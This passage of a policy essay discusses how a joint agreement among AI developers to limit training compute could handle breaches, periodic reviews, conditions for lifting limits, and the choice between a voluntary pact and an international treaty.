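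The agreement also has to say when a case passes to a government. The clearest trigger is a developer refusing access to evaluators, since nobody can dispute the refusal and no private body can force its way in. A second serious breach could be another. Against countries, Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and would allow stronger action to disrupt a dangerous project. Stronger action could start a conflict, so governments, not companies, should decide whether to take it.

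The agreement also needs a rule for how the other members respond to a breach. If one developer's breach immediately frees everyone else from the limit, the agreement ends with the first violation, or even the first rumour of one. Members could promise to keep to the limit for 30 days while evaluators investigate. A lead of a few months is long enough to allow that delay.

The penalties in a joint agreement may never be applied unless an outside judge decides when a member has broken it. In September OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. OpenAI presumably decided that it already had the controls required by its pledge to pause, and it may have been right, but outsiders had no say in that decision under the pledge. The first small breach of a joint agreement will be a good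 test, because if members settle it privately, they will probably settle the next one the same way.

### Dates for review

The moratoriums proposed for heritable editing would have lasted five or ten years, but an AI agreement needs a review every few months because algorithms improve threefold a year. At that rate, a limit of 10^26 operations allows as much capability after one year as 3 × 10^26 did at the start, so the limit has to be lowered repeatedly to stay equally strict.

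Members also have to decide what happens to the limit if they miss a review. A company could escape the limit by delaying the meeting if it lapses automatically, but cautious companies may never join if it continues indefinitely. A sensible compromise is to keep the limit in force but let any member leave after, say, 90 days' notice, so that the others can prepare.

The agreement should set conditions for lifting a limit as well as a date, because a date alone is not a reason to lift it. Pachocki would wait for companies to reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until a research field has solved alignment problems over a period of years and there is an established consensus that its methods work. Pachocki's condition suits a limit that companies expect to cross one day, but someone other than the companies should judge whether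 they have met the condition. If the first review is late, as WHO's was for genome editing, AI developers should take that at least as seriously as a breach of a limit.

### Willing companies or a treaty

A treaty would cover countries as well as companies and could impose real penalties. Scher and colleagues think an effective halt must eventually cover every country, but they concede that governments don't yet have the will for one. Waiting makes any later treaty harder to check, because chips spread and algorithms improve in the meantime.

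Wallach and colleagues also prefer a treaty but would not wait for one. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which states adopted as a non-binding document and later built on. In their plan for AI governance, only the body with enforcement powers needs a treaty. Scher and colleagues likewise propose starting with openness and confidence-building, as arms control efforts often have.

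If only willing companies adopt the speed limit, careful developers will give up their lead to careless ones. Registration, embedded evaluators and protection for staff barely slow a company down, so companies lose little by adopting them even if a rival does not. The American developers could also agree on a short joint slowdown, but it would have to total well under six months unless Chinese developers joined or the American lead turned out to be larger than it looks.

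If developers start voluntarily, legislators might take that as a reason to do nothing, which is why the state lawmakers asked for a pact alongside laws. But waiting seems riskier, because governments are most likely to sign a treaty after a serious accident, and they would then need trained inspectors and tested methods within weeks.
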